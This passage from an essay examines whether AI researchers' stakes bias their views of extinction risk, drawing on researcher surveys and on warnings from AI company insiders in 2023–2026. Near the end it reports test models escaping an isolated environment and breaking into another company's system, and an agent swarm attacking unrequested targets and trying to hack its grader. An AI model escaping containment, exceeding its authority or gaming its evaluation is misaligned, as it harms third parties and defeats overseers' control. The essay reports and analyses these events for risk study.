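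The lack of a concrete danger is the most important of these differences, and it would have discouraged warnings even from people with no stake in the field. But studying a danger can make it concrete. Mirror bacteria looked like an exciting project until specialists spent months working out what the bacteria would do if they escaped. No group of AI researchers did comparable work on Wiener's argument from 1960 or Good's from 1965. Such work would have been harder for them, because the biologists could draw on a century of experiments with real bacteria and immune systems, and there was no intelligent machine to study. Still, the AI researchers who met in 1972 could have set out what evidence would make them worry, and their stake in the field may be one reason they didn't.

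## What surveys of AI researchers show

The record so far consists mostly of people who spoke publicly. Anonymous surveys also reach researchers who have not, so they could measure whether people with more to lose rate the danger lower than equally informed colleagues do. AI researchers have answered several large surveys about danger since 2016, but nobody designed one to make that comparison.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

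AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace led all four rounds, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and each time she wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all the questions from 2016 and went to researchers who had published at the same two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the next round, which drew on six publication venues. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

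| Round | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean was higher, at 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, according to the lecture slides *Thousand Authors*. A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers gave that outcome a probability of 5% or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*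 points out that this is easy to misread as 5% of researchers expecting disaster.

"Extremely bad" might include results well short of extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%. A different group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability cannot logically be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Mentioning a specific cause was apparently enough to double the median, so small differences between surveys mean little.

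In December 2024, the median answer to the general question was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very large numbers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift can move the middle respondent from one round number to the next. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did across all three wordings. Concern probably grew somewhat, and it did not fall, even though AI companies were spending more than ever. Over the same period, respondents also came to expect machines to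 overtake people sooner, which fits Selman's view that researchers worry more as machines become more capable.

These answers do not look like those of a field in denial, and neither did the answers to Michie's poll half a century earlier. But a field's average answer is weak evidence of whether researchers' stake in their work distorts their estimates. If that stake had led every researcher to halve an honest estimate of 20%, the result would be the same 10%.

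### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a different survey method and produced a very different headline result. The team, based at University College London (UCL), collected 165,226 names from papers on AI posted online between 2020 and early 2024. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the share who started the questionnaire. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

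The survey included one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with some answers placed in as many as three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it.

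The 3.4% leaves out several related worries. Another 4.0% of answers were about aligning AI with human values or keeping control of it, 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% were unspecified fears about safety, and 1.0% were about people losing their power to act. With the 3.4%, these add up to 12%, slightly more than the share for malicious use, but the true total is probably lower because an answer could fall into more than one category. Even alone, 3.4% is less negligible than it sounds, since the most common worry drew only a tenth of the answers.

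The two surveys measure different things. Requiring a probability of extinction makes all respondents consider the same danger and produces numbers even from people who had never thought about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking this way promotes the idea of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a forecast hides how uncertain scientists are. An open question avoids these problems, but it records only the worry that comes to mind first. If a hundred researchers all saw a 10% chance of extinction in some distant decade, but had all seen a faked video that week, they could all name misinformation, and the results would show no one worried about extinction.

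The AI Impacts surveys contain both kinds of answer. In December 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi found a similar pattern in 2023 contradictory, because he would be extremely concerned about a 10% chance of extinction. Some respondents may have expected the danger to arrive after the thirty years. Others may have written 10% to mean "unlikely, but who knows", without believing it enough to worry. The probabilities therefore probably overstate how much researchers worry, and the open question understates how many take the danger seriously.

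Defensiveness could show in what people blame, as well as in how worried they are. Nearly a quarter of the UCL answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. These answers treat the technology as neutral and blame its users, much as Samuel did when he accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Karanam, who did most of the team's coding, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this emphasis matches technology enthusiasts' calls to regulate the use of AI but not its development.

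However, two thirds of the same researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence on research priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed over three rounds also gave developers, along with governments and other regulators, the most responsibility for addressing the risks. People trying to protect their own work would be unlikely to give these answers.

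### Ignorance or interest

Some experts may be unworried only because they do not know the arguments, in which case the disagreement might have nothing to do with the stakes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people. Of these, 66% were university researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from doing harm. The answers fell into two broad groups. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can always turn off, while others thought advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first view is close to Samuel's position in 1960, and the second is close to Russell's current position.

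Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself. That point is the core of the modern warning, yet 63% had never heard of the term or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

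The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Safety researchers may account for part of it, because they learn these terms at work and mostly chose the work because they were worried. General ignorance of AI does not explain the scepticism either. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine learning technique, were more likely to agree that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about (a correlation of 0.28). Knowing about instrumental convergence was not significantly correlated with that belief.

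Ignorance and interest are hard to separate because people choose what to read. A researcher who finds the subject threatening can avoid it for his whole career and truthfully report that he has never heard of instrumental convergence. Field's questionnaire got around this problem by randomly assigning each person one of four passages to read: a piece by Russell on aligning AI with human aims, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. When Field repeated the questions about beliefs, opinions had moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages about danger had no more effect than the neutral article.

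If people were unworried only because they had never seen the arguments, reading the passages should have changed some of their minds. But five minutes of reading is very little, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. Field says that people "may both be defensive" and find it hard to update their beliefs. They may also have found the passages poor. One respondent made the reasonable objection that the text naively extrapolated from a graph.

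Sceptics about the danger did not usually want their colleagues to ignore it. In Field's survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the public has exaggerated a danger can still want experts to work on it, and a count of dismissive remarks would wrongly class that person as unconcerned.

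### Comparing people with different stakes

AI has no equivalent of the climatologists in Doran and Zimmerman's survey. The closest comparison is between employees of AI companies and university researchers, which assumes that company employees have more money at stake.

Field's industry group was the most eager to build human-level AI, with 36% wanting it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. The answers about danger were less consistent. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before participants read the passages.

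| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

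Industry researchers were more dismissive than academics on the first two statements and less dismissive on the other three. They rejected the claim that safety work wastes time even more strongly than the safety researchers did. The industry averages appear to come from only 14 people, and chance would often produce gaps of this size. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger. It could reflect knowledge, self-selection, or the safety researchers' stake in the danger being real.

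The UCL survey included many more people from outside universities. Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. This is the most direct evidence that employers do not determine who fears extinction, but it is limited because only 23% of respondents worked in industry or government, and 3.4% of them would be about thirty people, too few to reveal a modest difference.

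Researchers in firms and universities did differ on other questions. Those in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as we would expect from people who feel their work is under attack. Almost none of them named AI's environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. This may be a blind spot, since companies cause this damage directly by running large computing centres. But firm employees were also more likely to worry about lost jobs (9% against 7%), another harm their own products may cause. They also worried more about hype, perhaps because employees who see the product every day know where the advertising exaggerates.

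Seniority and subfield are weaker guides to a person's stake, and the surveys provide little evidence on either. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected human-level machines. If senior researchers had been protecting their life's work by putting the danger further off, they should have given later dates. But the question was about dates and, like Etzioni's poll, cannot show what people thought of the danger itself. In 2023, researchers from the four newly added venues, which included both general AI and machine learning conferences, gave answers similar to those from NeurIPS and ICML, though a conference is a very rough measure of how close someone's work is to general intelligence.

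O'Donovan and colleagues found a clearer division by belief. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The believers also tended to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Like the transhumanists, people who think the technology will work are both more afraid of it and more eager for it. Among the disbelievers, 10% worried most about hype. Their doubt that such a machine will exist is enough to explain why so few of them feared it, whatever their stake in the field.

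In surveys, AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, against 57% of the British public in an official survey. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, against 17% of American adults. Researchers' stake in AI could explain this gap, but so could their greater knowledge of it or a tendency for hopeful people to enter the field. The two groups differ mostly about benefits. When researchers and the British public chose AI's harms from the same list, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

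O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others. Bao and others classified 41% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public. Motivated reasoning should have led these scientists to play down the risks, but they did not.

The American public may be at least as worried about extinction from AI as researchers are. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The researchers gave probabilities instead, and hardly anybody would call a 10% chance "likely", so the figures cannot be compared directly.

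Professional forecasters are a better comparison group because they have no career in AI to protect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimate risks and try to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. If a stake in AI made people complacent, we would expect the forecasters to be more worried than the specialists. But many of the specialists studied AI's risks rather than building it, so they had a stake in the danger being taken seriously, and the forecasters knew much less about the technology.

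None of these surveys reports answers by financial interest, and no survey of AI researchers appears to have included a question about it. Nobody has published a comparison between researchers who own shares in an AI company and equally expert ones who do not, or between researchers with industry grants and those with government grants. A researcher's employer is a poor substitute for this information, because a professor may consult for several companies and a company engineer may work on a product that public alarm would not affect.

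### The people who did not answer

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 replied, and the UCL survey had an even lower response rate. By comparison, 31% of the earth scientists Doran and Zimmerman invited took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had been less likely to open the questionnaire, although the organisers had tried to reduce this bias.

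Nonresponse could have biased this result. If the 10% who replied in 2024 were twice as likely as the rest to see at least a 10% chance of disaster, the 51% of respondents who hold that opinion would correspond to 25.5% of everyone else, or about 28% of all the researchers invited. That would still be a large minority, but the median would be under 10%. The bias could also run the other way, since worried employees may not reply for fear that somebody could trace their answers, even in an anonymous survey.

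The people missing from these surveys make it especially hard to test the conflict-of-interest explanation. According to Portfolio, the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because their staff publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Researchers at those companies have the most to lose. The UCL survey relied on volunteers, more than three quarters of whom worked in universities. Neither survey includes people who stayed out of AI or left it because they feared its consequences.

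The latest answers are also nearly two years old, and newer polls are small. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run.

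### A survey that could settle the matter

Researchers would learn more by writing to 1,500 people, paying them properly and contacting them until most had replied than by sending 20,000 invitations that most people ignore. To reliably detect a difference between 40% and 50% in the share who see a serious danger, they would need about 390 respondents with a large stake and 390 with a small one, but Field's survey had fewer than twenty from industry.

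The questionnaire would have to measure what respondents have at stake: shares and options, consulting income, grant sources, and how much of their reputation depends on a single method. It should also test how well they know the arguments, using questions with right and wrong answers instead of asking how familiar a term sounds. Researchers could then compare people who know the arguments equally well but have different amounts at stake.

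Researchers could try to separate bias from greater knowledge by giving the same survey to virologists and asking both groups to rate the danger of an AI escaping control and of a laboratory virus starting a pandemic. Each group would have a stake in only one of these dangers. If each group rated the danger from its own field lower than the other group did, either stake or inside knowledge would be influencing the answers. Comparing shareholders with equally well-informed people who hold no shares would then help show which.

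Testing for self-selection requires surveying the same people over time. Some AI researchers leave universities for companies every year. If their estimates of the danger fall after they move, while those of colleagues who stay do not, the new job has probably changed their opinions. If their estimates were already lower than those of their colleagues before they moved, the job attracted people who were less worried. Surveying doctoral students before they choose an employer would show any such difference early.

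To detect silence, the organisers could tell a random half of the respondents that their names would appear beside their answers, then compare the two groups to see how much people hold back in public. To detect postponement, they could ask everyone to write down what evidence would persuade them to act, and return to them when that evidence appeared.

A survey of the people with the most at stake would need the cooperation of the companies that employ them, or at least a list of those companies' research staff. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this to become harder, because companies increasingly dominate AI research and have an interest in secrecy.

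## Warnings from inside AI companies, 2023–2026

The surveys mostly miss staff at the leading AI companies, but many of them have spoken publicly since 2023. They have far more at stake than Michie or McCarthy did. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to limit how fast companies like his could develop AI.

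Warnings from the AI industry became more common and more alarming as the money grew. If a larger stake made people deny a danger, the warnings should have become rarer. Critics now accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own product, which nobody accused the oil industry of doing.

### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he had once thought machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer did.

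By this account, Hinton thought the danger too remote to worry about for most of his career, and once he did worry, his job made it awkward to say so. He resigned at 75, already holding the highest award in computer science. Like Good, he spoke most plainly when he had little left to lose, as the conflict-of-interest explanation predicts. But he had also just watched chatbots improve much faster than he expected, which could have alarmed him at any age.

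On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* names some of the hundreds of signers, who included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By contrast, in 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

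The organisers said people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and they wanted to show how many experts shared those concerns. A short joint statement is a sensible way to help people speak up, because each signer risks less when many sign. But the statement contained no request for action. Two months earlier, Bengio and Elon Musk had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. None of the three laboratory heads signed that letter, and their companies continued training models.

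### From the July letter to the November essay

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay on the dangers of superhuman AI. He named the companies building it as one source of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's system. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

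The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. The number of signers grew from 1,134 at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*) to more than 1,300. They included Amodei, two of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

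Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic endorsed it too. A junior engineer at either company therefore risked little by signing. The letter is good evidence that these companies were not trying to hide the danger, but weaker evidence of what their staff would have said against their employers' wishes.

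Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

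Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the new development was open agreement from important staff who remained at the company. Hubinger voiced his agreement weeks before his employer planned to sell shares to the public, and reporters described him as still employed there.

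Hubinger's career also shows how the line between insiders and outsiders has moved. He previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has long worried about loss of control, joined its board that September. Some people who fear the technology now choose to work at the companies, which explains part of the change since 2009. It does not explain the warnings from Coxon, who built models for a living, or from Hinton.

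On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because the break-in disclosed by OpenAI had turned out to be the work of a swarm of AI agents. The agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

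Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in the authoritarian states. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). President Trump rejected the idea and, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

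The warnings continued through November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people could lose control of self-improving machines and that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him saying that a good future probably required the whole industry to act "meaningfully" differently. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for federal law. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

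Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey said 10%. These estimates are for different questions, but Amodei and Musk, who are among the people with the most money at stake, did not give low numbers.

### Whether the warnings are advertisements

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark soon after the extinction statement that it should be treated with suspicion. He knew many of the signers and thought most of them sincere, but asked why the people profiting from AI were leading the campaign to fear it. He argued that warning about a distant catastrophe costs companies little, since "mitigating extinction" would probably come down to vague papers, workshops and donations, while fixing the bias, errors, surveillance and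 job losses that AI already causes would take staff and money. He also called doomsaying "great marketing" because the threat of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and a manager who hears that AI could end the world may worry mainly about falling behind competitors who use it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI looked like a "media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it was. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face thought it drew attention away from how companies got their data and from the false information their systems produced. The critics could also point to Sam Altman, who signed the statement a week after saying OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of its planned AI law. He was resisting a rule in that law about disclosing copyrighted training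 data.

This suspicion has weak points. Calo based it partly on his judgement that the risk was low, because there was "no obvious path" from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could evade every attempt to contain it. Three years later such programs had broken out of a test environment and attacked a real company, though they had not evaded every attempt at containment. He also predicted that companies would respond with papers and workshops, but by late 2026 one had postponed training its main product.

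The claim that warnings about extinction distract from other harms is also hard to confirm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American policy to follow that year's warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the gravest risks. Attention to extinction may have brought some attention to other harms. But the complaint persists. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes a NeurIPS keynote in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticised researchers for discussing extinction while neglecting problems such as chatbot addiction.

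An advertiser would also choose a different message. A company gains by saying that its product is powerful, and may gain by saying that other people could misuse it, but it gains much less by admitting that it cannot control the product. Customers who give an AI agent access to their systems have good reason to be put off by a swarm that attacked strangers to improve its grade. Many people took Hubinger's remark that there was no plan as "a nightmare communications gaffe", though others took it as deliberate fear marketing before the share sale.

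The share sale did not create these opinions, since Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI's risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed, and Hinton began to warn when he left Google. The sale could still have affected how often and how vividly Anthropic's leaders expressed them. It raised a record sum, which suggests that investors either didn't believe the warnings or expected both danger and profits. Either way, the warnings have cost Anthropic little in the stock market, which makes them weak evidence of danger.

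Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of AAAI, has pointed out that both sides have funders to please. Organisations that warn of extinction must persuade donors that the threat is real, and AI researchers must persuade their funders that it is not a reason to stop. His point is fair, but because it applies to both sides, pointing out motives cannot settle the argument. Some people face both pressures at once. Hubinger's salary comes from a company that builds AI, and his job exists because the company takes AI's dangers seriously.

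### Whether the warnings invite rules that shut out rivals

The other accusation is about regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulation designed around the largest laboratories, which can afford "armies of lawyers", would let them write the rules and keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch.

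Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because he expects AI to filter most of the information people receive. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta gave away many of its models while he worked there and rules against freely available models would have hurt the company.

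Amodei's September essay gives critics some support. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and Anthropic was arguably the leader. Karpf makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), noting that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and telling investors about $30 trillion in possible revenue. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but his objection that an industry should not police itself applies either way.

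A slowdown could also suit all the leading companies financially. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best thing to offer investors. Each company spends so much partly because its rivals do, so an agreement to slow down could save them all money, much as a treaty limiting warships saves money for the navies that sign it.

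The details of the proposals fit the accusation less well. A company writing rules for its own benefit would want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei asks for the opposite on both points. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying them should not protect a company from liability. The rules would also apply only to companies at the frontier, so a video start-up would not need lawyers to comply. For a newcomer that wanted to compete at the frontier, legal fees would be small next to the billions it would already have to spend on computers.

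The accusation of self-interest is more convincing when it concerns open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. In July 2026 several AI companies signed a letter defending these models, and Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned of authoritarian governments and of people misusing models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the output of another's. A crackdown would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitations of Claude, so nobody can infer the company's motive from the proposal alone.

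### What the warnings cost

Actions that cost money are better evidence, because a company that only wanted publicity would avoid them. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had moved, or was moving, more than a hundred people from improving its models to safety and security work. Its researchers must also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop future models, except for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

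Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a rival was ready to use the time. The delay therefore seems to have put Anthropic at a real disadvantage. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time, and the announcement came after the company had raised its money.

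The delay also interrupted work that had been speeding up. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It reported on 5 November that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, the other 46 weeks of the year at the doubled speed would equal 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic would still advance 77% further than in a full year at the old speed. The delay sets Anthropic back in its race with Google and OpenAI, but it is hardly a slowdown compared with 2025.

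Altman's main sacrifice looks smaller, because OpenAI did not seem to be planning the listing he ruled out. On the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* mentions that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027.

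Individual employees have sometimes risked more, in proportion to what they had. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to hold a record share sale. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and accepted that loss so that he could speak freely. His willingness to lose the shares is about as strong as evidence of sincerity gets, though he could still be mistaken.

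### Contracts and the law

The news site Vox made Kokotajlo's case public in May 2024, when it reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, some of which Altman had signed. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

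A clause like this works even if the company never enforces it, since a former employee with most of their savings in company shares is unlikely to risk breaking it. It also damages the historical record, because former staff who say nothing critical may be content or may have signed one. No researcher in the 1970s is known to have faced such a contract. McCarthy worked for a university and had no shares to lose, so whatever kept his colleagues quiet was subtler.

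In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that without effective government oversight they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies" that might be failing to act, as quoted in The Hill. They asked companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct. Building a machine that may escape human control was not illegal, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection.

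California partly closed this gap with a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing safety incidents, and only reports to officials or to people inside the company. For both reasons, it would probably not protect a pretraining researcher who posted a warning publicly, as Coxon did. A bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect a wider range of AI workers nationwide.

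Legal protection helps only people who already believe they have something to report. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the June letter, has asked what could guide him to the right decision even when he is biased or "subtly influenced by the people around" him. He warns against just choosing the action that seems to have the best consequences, since the people who joined the Manhattan Project could justify joining that way too. He proposes following principles that limit the damage if he is wrong. This resembles the exercise in which the business students listed the weaknesses of their own case, which narrowed the gap between them.

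### Warning and building at the same time

Oil companies kept their scientists' accurate forecasts out of their newspaper advertisements and paid to promote doubt instead. AI executives have told the public roughly what their own researchers tell them and have continued to build AI. So the claim that having a stake in a technology leads people to deny its dangers is wrong for the people in this section. But people can also protect their work from a warning by accepting it and concluding that they must carry on.

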